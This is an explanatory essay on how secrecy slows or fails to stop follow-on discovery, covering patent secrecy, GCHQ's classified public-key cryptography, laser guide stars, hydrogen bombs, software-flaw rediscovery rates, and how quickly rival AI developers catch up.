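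Du Pont controlled patent rights over important types of genetically engineered mice and set strict terms for their use. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier access for academic researchers. *Of Mice and Academics* (Fiona Murray and co-authors, 2009) compared follow-on research on those mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. Follow-on work on the covered mice increased, and much of the increase came from researchers exploring new lines of study. Scientists had already published papers describing the mice, so the restriction lay in the legal terms and the cost. The agency may also have negotiated over mice for which demand was already growing, which could explain some of the increase. Still, the result suggests that restrictions can remove unusual projects first, because researchers will put up with paperwork more readily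 for a central project than for a speculative one.

### Work that depends on privacy

All these studies begin with knowledge that somebody had already produced, but a company may not do the work at all if it expects rivals to copy the result. In 1999, 26 Nobel laureates made this argument in a letter to the US Senate, warning that publishing patent applications early would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

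Their prediction seems to have been wrong for that law. Publicly listed firms in the fields where publication sped up the most increased their research spending afterwards. Spending rose by about 4 percent for each additional 16 months or so that the law brought publication forward. Applicants could opt out of early publication if they gave up foreign patents, but only about 8.6 percent did.

But the 1999 law still let inventors obtain a patent and then claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention since publication. Inventors who have to publish without these rights are in a much weaker position, so we can't infer from the law what they would do.

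Trade-secret law bears more directly on the question because it protects companies that publish nothing. Most US states have adopted a uniform statute that strengthens companies' claims against people who steal their secrets. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a study of these state laws by the economist Ivan Png, *Law and Innovation* (2017), as evidence that secrecy can increase private research spending. De Rassenfosse's team could not have detected this benefit in their own study, because the inventors they studied had applied for patents, expected to publish, and learned of the secrecy only after doing the work. But research spending is an imperfect measure of progress because it also rises when several companies pay to discover the same thing.

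A company can have good reasons for secrecy even when secrecy leaves companies as a group worse off. *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (Dasaratha, 2020) models firms that make new technologies by combining their own ideas with ideas learned from others. A more open firm learns more but also gives more away, and it earns nothing from a technology if a competitor knows all the ideas behind it. In the model, firms choose so little openness that ideas barely spread. If all of them were slightly more open, innovation and average profits would rise steeply, but no firm gains by opening up alone. Dasaratha suggests paying for researchers who have no reason to keep secrets, such as academics, to carry ideas between companies. The result assumes that competition eliminates profits. If firms can still earn something after a rival catches up, they have less reason to be secretive.

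Some evidence suggests that secrecy harms the public most where inventors value it most. The 1999 law had larger effects on citations to the patents that did appear in fields where more applicants opted out of early publication. Opting out is only a rough sign of how much inventors value secrecy, but the pattern raises a concern about any policy that lets the holders of knowledge decide alone what to withhold.

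### How the effects compare

The studies measure different things, so the percentages in the table can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | What changed | Type of restriction | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Rassenfosse and colleagues | Secrecy orders of three years or more | Forced secrecy | 29–41% fewer citations to the patents behind the secret invention |
| Iaria and colleagues | War and boycott after 1914 | Loss of nearly all contact | About 30% lower output for US biochemists relative to biologists |
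| Hegde and colleagues | US publication 1.5 to 2 years sooner | Slower access | 14.7% more citations over ten years |
| Furman and colleagues | A patent library opened nearby | Costlier access | 8–20% more local patents |

Only the peacetime secrecy orders resemble the wartime programme that Gross studied. His main estimate also uses a different unit from those in the other studies. The study of engineered mice belongs with the studies of more expensive access.

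The best available estimate is that forced secrecy in peacetime reduces follow-on work, as measured by citations, by about a third. This estimate comes from 297 secret patents, most of them in fields with military uses, and it leaves out any research that exists only because its owners could keep it private.

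## What happened to public-key cryptography while it was classified?

Citation counts show roughly how much follow-on work secrecy prevents, but not what that work would have been. Public-key cryptography is a rare case where secret and open work on the same methods can be compared. Mathematicians at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main methods between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. American academics found the same methods by 1977 and published them. Both groups had much the same mathematics, so differences in how they used it are some evidence of what secrecy changed, although their purposes also differed.

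### The key-distribution problem

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, typically a long string of random digits. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient needed the same key, so one had to get it safely to the other before they could exchange encrypted messages. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks that sent vetted riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and a US government office that moved tons of keys around the world every day.

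If every pair of users has its own key, a network of n users needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 45 for ten users and 499,500 for a thousand. In the 1960s armed forces were giving encryption equipment to lower and lower levels of command, and somebody had to deliver, guard and destroy the keys for each device. Clifford Cocks, one of the three inventors of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, recalls in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that the agency wanted an alternative because of the cost.

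### Ellis's proof

James Ellis worked in the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that made codes for the British government. Like his colleagues, he assumed that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis credits a wartime report from the Bell telephone company with changing his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he knew what he had added. The caller needed no secret, because the recipient took part in the encryption.

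Ellis wondered whether the same could be done with ordinary digital messages. The question came to him in bed one night, and by his account the proof took a few minutes. Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, treated any cipher machine as a huge look-up table that gives one output for each input. His scheme has three tables, and the eavesdropper may own copies of them all:

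1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x.
2. The sender uses x and the message p to find an entry in the second table, and sends that entry, z.
3. The recipient uses z and k to find an entry in the third table, which is p.

The entries in the first table are in random order, so an eavesdropper who sees x can find k only by searching the whole table. Working back from z to the message takes a similar search. With numbers 100 binary digits long, each search could cover 2^100 entries, or about a million million million million million. The third table always gives the right answer because its maker fills it in from the other two.

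Ellis stressed that nobody could build such tables. He had shown only that the idea, which he called "non-secret encryption", was logically possible. It still needed mathematics that could replace the tables.

### Cocks's method

GCHQ took nearly four years to find a workable method of public-key cryptography. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) records that the agency's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think of a way to do it, and that several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Cocks joined in 1973 after leaving a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. About six weeks after he joined, a mentor described the problem to him as a search for a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and that evening he thought of multiplying prime numbers. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says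 it helped that he didn't know how many people had already failed.

*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a public-key system in little more than a page. The recipient chooses two large primes, P and Q, keeps them secret and sends out their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number smaller than N, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder (the result "modulo N"). Someone who knows P and Q can easily recover the message from the remainder.

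Suppose the message is 2 and the primes are 7 and 11, so the public number is 77. The sender computes 2 to the power 77 modulo 77 and sends the result, 18. The recipient needs a number whose product with 77 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That number is 53, because 77 × 53 = 4,081, which is 1 more than 68 × 60. The recipient then computes 18 to the power 53 modulo 77 and gets back 2.

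Ellis describes a variant that uses the single power 53. Cocks used two smaller calculations, which are quicker on a computer. Dividing 18³ by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18⁵ by 7. The message must therefore be 2, the only number below 77 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 11 or 7.

An eavesdropper who sees 77 and 18 needs the two primes to find the 60. Anyone can factorise 77, but Cocks estimated that the number of steps needed to factorise N grows roughly with the fourth root of N. For a 200-digit N, the number of steps is about 50 digits long. The work of encrypting grows only with the square or cube of the number of digits.

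### Williamson's key exchange

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, soon found a different solution. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a method that sends the message across the line three times, like a box sent by post. The sender padlocks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back, and the sender removes the first padlock and posts it again for the recipient to open. The box is always locked in transit. Instead of using padlocks, each side raises the message to a secret power.

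In the autumn of 1974 he found a simpler scheme in which the two sides create a shared key instead of sending a message. They can then use the key in an ordinary cipher. They agree publicly on a base and a modulus, say 2 and 11. One side secretly picks 3 and sends 2 to the power 3, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4, calculates 2 to the power 4, which is 16, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power and divides by 11. Both 5 to the power 3 and 8 to the power 4 leave a remainder of 4, which is the key. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 5, and with large enough numbers there is no known quick way to compute the key from them on an ordinary computer.

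Williamson did not write up the idea until 10 August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. He explained there that he had delayed partly out of embarrassment. He had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove that his earlier method was secure.

### The same ideas in the open

While the work was classified, outside researchers made the same discoveries. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* traces this open history almost month by month. Whitfield Diffie, working with Martin Hellman at Stanford University, thought of public-key encryption in May 1975. In his version, each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt them. Hellman found the key exchange method in May 1976, and Diffie presented it at a conference in New York that June. In April 1977, Ron Rivest,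 Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a method based on prime numbers, named RSA after their initials. Cocks's classified method is a special case of RSA.

| Idea | GCHQ | Open research | Gap | From GCHQ's date to disclosure in December 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with no shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie, May 1975; public June 1976 | 5 years 4 months to the idea, 6 years 5 months to the public talk | 27 years 11 months |
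| Working method based on primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | 24 years 1 month |
| Key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974; written up August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976; public June 1976 | About a year and a half to the idea; GCHQ's report came 2 months after the public talk | About 23 years |
| Digital signatures | None | Diffie, May 1975 | No GCHQ date | Not applicable |

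GCHQ's lead shrank with each step. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while researchers working in the open took 23 months to get from Diffie's idea to RSA. One comparison cannot establish a rule, and the Americans had somewhat better computers in mind. But GCHQ had to wait for a number theorist to join, while publishing the problem would have brought it to many number theorists at once.

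The insiders also misjudged how close their rivals were. When Ellis saw an early draft by Diffie and Hellman in 1976, he remarked that they were where he had started in 1969. In July 1976 he wrote that the pair had little idea how to make their scheme work, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's historical centre. But Diffie had publicly described the key exchange a month earlier.

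Open publication can also be slow. In the autumn of 1974, about when Williamson found his method, Ralph Merkle, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to agree on a key over a tapped line. One person sends a large batch of encrypted puzzles, and the recipient solves one at random and uses the key inside it. An eavesdropper has to solve a great many puzzles to find the right one. Merkle's instructor was unimpressed, and a journal rejected the paper in October 1975, two months after he submitted it. It appeared in April 1978, after RSA.

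### Rumours, and doubts about the British account

Diffie learned some details of the British work in about 1980 or 1981. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) traces his interest to remarks by Admiral Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, who said that the agency had discovered public-key methods and locked them away. Ellis put off several requests from Diffie before meeting him in a Cheltenham pub in 1982. According to Ellis's memo of the meeting, Diffie suddenly asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis thought he had given away practically nothing. These rumours reached Diffie at least three years after RSA, so they cannot explain the rediscovery of public-key cryptography.

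GCHQ put Ellis's history and the technical papers on the web in December 1997, but CESG would not supply the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because historians could not check whether anyone had altered the dates or the wording. Diffie nevertheless accepted GCHQ's claim.

Later evidence mostly supports this account. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, announced the release of facsimiles of two Ellis papers from 1970. The scan of Ellis's original report, marked SECRET, closely matches the web version. An NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976, which Bomgardner quotes, is stronger evidence because it is independent of anything GCHQ chose to publish two decades later. In it, Andrew Arenth described a top-secret 1974 paper in which Williamson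 based non-secret encryption on the difficulty of computing logarithms in a finite field. Williamson's paper cites Cocks's note of November 1973.

The autumn 1974 date for Williamson's key exchange is less well supported. His only paper on it is from August 1976, two months after Diffie's talk, so the earlier date depends on the recollections of Ellis and Cocks. However, Williamson describes the paper as much delayed, and he cites neither Diffie nor Hellman.

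Inman's claim that the NSA invented public-key cryptography first has much less support. Bellovin takes it seriously in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*. He reports that Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA official, traced the agency's invention to a 1962 memorandum by President Kennedy on locks for nuclear weapons. But nobody has produced an NSA paper describing the method, and the released parts of the Kennedy documents don't mention it.

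### Why GCHQ made little use of it

GCHQ considered building the system and decided, "quite correctly at the time" in Cocks's view, that it was too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow. In 1976, Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 binary digits of key. He also thought that purpose-built equipment could easily reach the speed of a telegraph, and that existing technology was good enough. The two men can both be right, because GCHQ wanted the system in order to save money, and a working machine that cost more than couriers would not have done that.

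The missing proof of security also worried Williamson. He wrote that he needed someone who knew more number theory, and that he lacked the background to follow recent papers on computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation requires. Campbell blames secrecy for this, since an academic could have consulted the best people in the world. That is only partly fair, because Williamson could read the open journals and his colleague Cocks was a number theorist. But he could not write to a complexity theorist to ask whether his method was sound.

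Ellis's 1970 report contradicts some critics' claim that GCHQ failed to see what public-key cryptography was for. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, wrote that the British did not envisage it as a solution to key management, and van Oorschot, following Diffie, finds no sign of that use in the report. But Ellis began the report by complaining that secure traffic requires a parallel flow of secret information, and he later called "remote key setting" a "very profitable use" for his system. The same words appear in the scan of the original, so they were not added later.

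### The missed signature

Schneier's claim that digital signatures never occurred to the British is better supported. A digital signature is a number that only one person could have produced from a given message and that anyone can check. Diffie, in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, presents it as the mirror image of encryption: one person encrypts a message so that many people can read it.

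Cocks's method already contained everything needed for digital signatures. In the example above, the recipient can sign the message 2 by raising it to the secret power 53 modulo 77, which gives 74. Anyone can then raise 74 to the public power 77, modulo 77, and get back 2. Only someone who knows the primes could have found 74 deliberately. (Real systems use far larger numbers and add further precautions.) GCHQ therefore had a signature scheme from November 1973 without knowing it. In his 1987 history, Ellis praised RSA for using the same process in both directions because this "simplifies the equipment needed". He deliberately left specific applications out of that history, so the absence of signatures from it proves little, but none of the released reports from the 1970s proposes them either.

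Diffie found digital signatures because he was looking for them. In 1970 he was working at Stanford for the computer scientist John McCarthy, who was interested in buying and selling through home terminals. Diffie wondered what could replace a handwritten signature on a contract. A shared key would not work, because either party could forge a message and blame the other. He also distrusted central authorities and disliked any system in which one handed out the keys.

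Schneier argues that GCHQ missed the potential of public-key cryptography because an army distributes keys down its chain of command and has no need to deal securely with strangers. This explains the lack of interest in commerce, but governments had uses for signatures too. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the command and control of American nuclear weapons, learned of public-key cryptography from Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column of August 1977. He was about to fly to Australia to give a talk, and Bellovin recounts that he tore it up and wrote a new one on the plane. By 1986, according to Campbell, American monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan used RSA. GCHQ had shared Cocks's idea with allied intelligence agencies, but it apparently had not reached Simmons, who could see how to use it.

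The omission probably hurt GCHQ's own project as well. Cocks lists authentication among the agency's concerns about using the new methods. Someone sending a message cannot tell whether a public key received over an open line came from the intended recipient or from an enemy who replaced it. A trusted party can vouch for a public key by signing it, and in 1978 Loren Kohnfelder, an MIT undergraduate, proposed certificates that do this. Cocks's slides on the period are terse, but they seem to mean that Ellis learned how to solve the authentication problem from Diffie and Hellman's draft.

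### What the secrecy cost

If GCHQ had published Cocks's note at once, outsiders would have had a working method about three and a half years sooner. Publishing Ellis's proof in 1970 might have saved them more time. If they had then taken the same 23 months they later needed, they would have had a method by the end of 1971, more than five years before RSA, which is about the longest delay the dates can support.

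Most civilians would not have noticed if public-key cryptography had been published earlier. Cocks dates the first commercial products to about 1985, eight years after RSA, and van Oorschot finds little effect on society before March 1995, when the Netscape browser began to use public-key methods to protect credit-card numbers. Widespread use had to wait for fast, cheap computers and then for the internet, and an earlier paper would not have sped up either. Treaty verification might have come sooner, because engineers were ready to use digital signatures at once, but only if some reader had noticed that Cocks's method could also produce them.

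Publication in 1973 would probably also have prevented or narrowed the US patent on RSA. Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History* notes that software developers everywhere could use RSA freely only after that patent expired in September 2000. Secrecy may therefore have restricted the use of RSA for longer after its rediscovery than before it.

Secrecy also discouraged people from entering the field, though nobody can count how many stayed away. Hellman recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that most of his colleagues told him he was crazy to take up cryptography in the early 1970s. They doubted that he could discover anything the NSA did not already know, and they warned that the government would classify anything good.

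Once the subject was open, it developed in directions that GCHQ had not pursued. Merkle and Hellman published a scheme based on a different mathematical problem in 1978, and Shamir broke it in 1982. In 1984, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to prove that breaking a cipher is at least as hard as solving a stated mathematical problem, which is close to the assurance that Williamson had wanted. Other researchers found that RSA could fail if the powers were too small, or if an attacker could time the calculations. Later uses of public-key cryptography include the signatures that let a computer check a software update before installing it. GCHQ's few specialists had other work to do, and they probably would not have produced all this by themselves.

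The agency nevertheless had a case for secrecy in the 1970s. Its job was to protect British communications and read other people's, and it had no duty to publish its research. Ellis argued that cryptography, unlike other sciences, is fully valuable only when potential adversaries know as little as possible. A method too expensive for Britain to use could still be worth hiding if it would eventually help foreign governments protect their messages. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, feared this in 1979, when he predicted that public-key products would make the NSA analysts' work harder. By then the NSA was arguing with academics over their right to publish such work.

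The case for secrecy largely collapsed in 1977, when anyone could read about RSA in a magazine, but GCHQ kept its own papers secret for another twenty years. One reason, according to LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security*, is that the agency did not want to reveal how closely it worked with the NSA. Singh writes that GCHQ was about to go public in 1987 when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*, and the embarrassment made officials cautious again. GCHQ finally disclosed the work because Cocks was due to give a talk on new public-key research, and he and his colleagues expected the audience to ask whether he had worked on the earlier research.

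## How soon do outsiders find a secret result for themselves?

American academics reached GCHQ's main public-key ideas about 1.5 to 5.5 years after GCHQ did. In other fields, outsiders with no access to a secret result have taken from a few weeks to more than a decade to find it themselves. Much of the variation depends on what counts as the same result, because outsiders often reach an idea years before they can make it work.

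### The laser guide star

Stars look blurred from the ground because moving air distorts their light. In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed measuring the distortion and cancelling it with a mirror that changes shape. The measurement needs a bright star close to the object under study, so natural stars allow full correction at visible wavelengths over less than 1 percent of the sky. A laser can create an artificial star wherever an astronomer wants one.

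Julius Feinleib, who worked for a Massachusetts optics company, suggested this in 1981 in a classified proposal to the US Defense Department's research agency, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992). He wanted to focus a laser a few kilometres up and use the light that air molecules scattered back. In 1982 the physicist Will Happer proposed a better target, a layer of sodium atoms more than 90 kilometres up, well above the turbulence. His report, for a group of scientists who advise the US government, was also classified. The military wanted clear pictures of objects in space and a way to keep laser weapons focused. Some people who heard Happer present the idea regretted that they couldn't tell astronomers about it.

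Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, working in France, published the idea in 1985, four years behind Feinleib and three behind Happer. In 1987, Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner at the University of Illinois unknowingly began repeating the military's experiments.

Outsiders were much further behind in building the system. In 1983 a US Air Force team under Robert Fugate showed that it could accurately measure the distortion using light from a laser guide star, and by February 1989 the team had a telescope that corrected its images continuously. Thompson and Gardner produced a sodium beacon in January 1987, but they couldn't focus the laser well enough to measure anything, and then their funding stopped for two years. Thompson was still working towards the measurement in May 1991, when the Defense Department declassified much of its research. Thompson and Gardner were therefore more than seven years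 behind Fugate's first experiment, even though the idea had been public for six years.

Fugate announced the results to nearly 400 astronomers in Seattle. The Air Force historian Duffner writes in *Revolutionary Imaging* that the audience was stunned by how much work the military had already done. The European Southern Observatory already knew the idea, but it gave its own laser project higher priority because the declassified results had shown that the method worked.

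Rediscovery helped to end the secrecy. Researchers with access to the classified work saw from the open journals that others were about to repeat it, and pressed for its release so that taxpayers wouldn't pay for the same research twice. It also helped that the Cold War was ending and that the government had cancelled the laser weapon programme that needed the technique.

### Nuclear weapons

The hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start a much more powerful fusion reaction. American physicists worked out a practical two-stage design in early 1951, and Soviet physicists reached it in 1954. The table gives the dates of the first successful tests of such designs.

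| Country | First fission test | First successful two-stage test | Time between its own tests | Time after the American two-stage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 7 months |
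| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 9 months |

The last column overstates how well the secret was kept, because France and China started late. The time between each country's first fission bomb and its first hydrogen bomb is a better measure, though still a rough one. China was the fastest and France the slowest, although France had far more industry. French leaders gave the hydrogen bomb low priority for years, while China began work on it before testing a fission bomb. A government's effort can therefore matter more than how much it knows at the start.

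None of these is a pure case of rediscovery. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas about hydrogen bombs, though not the 1951 design, and French designers reportedly received a decisive hint from Britain in 1967. The length of the gap also depends on which test is counted. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion but lacked the two-stage design. Counting that test would cut the Soviet gap from three years to nine months.

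The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in California, once ran something close to a controlled experiment on rediscovery. It tested whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible fission bomb design from unclassified sources alone. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the experiment from May 1964 to April 1967. The "Nth country" was whichever state might next build a nuclear weapon. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965.

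The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, describes the precautions. The three men received security clearances because any weapon design they produced would be "born secret", but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal whether their approach was right.

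After about three person-years of work, spread over three years, they had a credible design. A weapons designer at the laboratory later told them it would have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb's.

The result shows that by the mid-1960s secrecy could no longer keep a fission design from determined and able physicists. It is weaker evidence of how long the secret would have lasted from 1945, because the physicists were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and could read two decades of open literature. Building a weapon also takes more than a design, and the National Security Archive regards access to nuclear material as the most significant barrier.

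### Why some secrets last longer

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases. When researchers in a field have the necessary tools and agree on what the problems are, several of them are likely to be close to the same answer. Merton thought many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if publication hadn't led them to stop. When a discovery is kept secret, other researchers don't have that reason to stop, so they may go on to make it themselves.

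Rediscovery takes longer when few outsiders are looking. Hardly any academics studied cipher design in the 1970s, which helps explain why differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, took about 16 years to appear in the open. Equipment also matters. Researchers could publish the laser guide star idea without a laser, but they needed a very good one to test it. Knowing that something can be done shortens the search, because researchers whose attempt fails have reason to try another method instead of concluding that the goal is impossible.

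Any list of such cases is biased because it leaves out secrets that nobody has rediscovered and that their holders have never released. It also leaves out results that outsiders found but that the original holder never admitted to having first, as in the public-key case before 1997. The intervals above therefore cover only secrets that outsiders found and that historians later heard about. A government can't use them to estimate how likely a particular secret is to be found, and their average would probably understate how long secrets last.

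### How often two people find the same software flaw

To avoid this bias, a study has to start with a collection of secrets and count how many of them other people later find. Software flaws make that possible. Some flaws let an attacker break into a computer, and a government that discovers one can report it for repair or keep it secret for spying. If the government keeps it secret, someone else may find the flaw and use it against that government's own citizens.

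*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used a private source's records of more than 200 programs for exploiting secret flaws, covering 2002 to 2016. More than half the flaws were still unknown to the public. Others found and disclosed about 5.8 percent of the flaws in the median year, less than 1 percent over 90 days, and 40 percent over the full 14 years.

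The rate varied greatly from year to year, so the yearly figure doesn't represent a constant risk. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a quarter of these programs last no more than about 18 months after the flaw is discovered, whereas losing a quarter of them at a steady 5.8 percent a year would take nearly five years. The average life was 6.9 years, so a collection contains some secrets that fail quickly and others that last a very long time.

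*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two parties reported the same serious flaw to a software developer, and found a higher rate. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 percent) had a second finder. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system. It was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure is based on just two duplicates among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the second reports arrived within about a month of the first.

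People still quote an earlier estimate of 15 to 20 percent, which The Hill reported in July 2017 in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, but it was too high. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates and that others were repeat reports from one person.

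After the correction, the Harvard rate is still about twice RAND's, partly because the two groups studied different flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws that would work in an attack, while many people who report bugs to companies use the same automatic tools and so find the same easy flaws. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for bug reports, fit this explanation. Its users rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 percent of those in the next category.

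The studies also differed in whose rediscoveries they counted. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so they would have missed a foreign spy agency that kept its discovery secret. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two separate parties, including the developer's own staff. But they could see duplicates only until the developer published a repair, after which nobody had much reason to send another report. Poor records also hid some duplicates. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

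RAND's figure is probably the better starting point for a spy agency's collection, though the true rate is probably somewhat higher because of the silent rediscoveries. The Harvard figure is more useful for flaws that many people are looking for.

### When AI searches for flaws

Both studies describe a period when people did most of the searching, with help from fairly simple tools. AI systems can now find flaws in real software without human help, and many more people can use them than could do the work themselves. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to November 2026. It gives no new yearly rediscovery rate and still cites RAND's, but its other findings suggest that the rate has risen.

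The number of published flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, and the number of people and groups credited with finding them rose from 3,987 to 10,326. Among flaws whose age is known, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. A government could have kept flaws like these secret for years. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed date for publishing the details. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

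This evidence is indirect. Fewer than 3 percent of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, and more discoveries don't necessarily mean more duplicate discoveries. If software contains enough undiscovered flaws, many searchers could work for years and rarely find the same one.

Experiments test more directly whether one AI system can repeat another's discovery. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE, the researchers' employer, had found with AI. The models were given the source code and told which files to examine, but not what the flaws were. The best model found 65 of the 95 (68 percent) in four attempts. When the models also had some background on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed the same 11. Most of the 21 were in web software written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine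 of the 11 were in C, the language of much basic computer infrastructure.

A smaller test gave a less impressive result. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic had released only to selected partners because the model was skilled at hacking. When given the right file, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none.

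Both experiments told the model which file contained the flaw, and finding that file may be most of the work in a large program. Some of the flaws may also have been described in the newer models' training data. Even so, the experiments suggest that a secret flaw is now at high risk of discovery if an ordinary model can spot it on a first reading. Flaws in old C code that are harder to find may still stay secret, at least until stronger models become widely available.

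### How far apart AI developers are

AI developers also keep methods from one another. The best-known case of a rival catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and most details of its training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining the method. R1 scored about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

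Four months is a poor estimate of how long the discovery took to repeat. DeepSeek had a head start, because in February 2024 it had published the training algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI had also given rivals a hint by announcing that o1 learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers, and that it improved with more practice and more time to think. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, the work wasn't fully independent.

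OpenAI's lead was longer if counted from its internal discovery. Press reports described a reasoning project there in November 2023, 14 months before R1. A company's lead time runs from its discovery until rediscovery or leakage ends its advantage, but outsiders usually know only the release date.

More recent estimates compare the leading models with open-weight models, which anyone can run because the numbers they learned in training are public. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is largely the same as comparing the leading models with Chinese ones. Lbath and colleagues bring together several measures, most of them based on skill at finding or exploiting software flaws.

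| Basis of the estimate | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|
| Release of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 after partners received Claude Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on GLM 5.3 | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| First documented case of finding real flaws without human help | About 10 months, or 14 at an expert's accuracy |

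The longest estimates are upper limits, because people may use a model for some time before anyone documents what it did. The shortest estimate is well supported on one task. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 built a complete working attack in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Four months of restricted access had therefore produced little lasting advantage on that task.

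These figures don't separate a shortage of ideas from a shortage of computing power, since a model's score depends on both, as well as on data and staff. For R1, however, DeepSeek reported that the reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Those sums exclude salaries and failed experiments, but they are small enough to suggest that computing power was not the main obstacle to copying o1. Once DeepSeek had a strong base model, it mostly needed to know what to try and how to make it work.

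That may not hold for a method that works only in a much larger model, because a rival could understand the idea but lack the chips to use it. It is also hard to separate a shortage of ideas from a shortage of chips, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so finds new ideas later.

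## How do secrets leak, and how long does a lead last?

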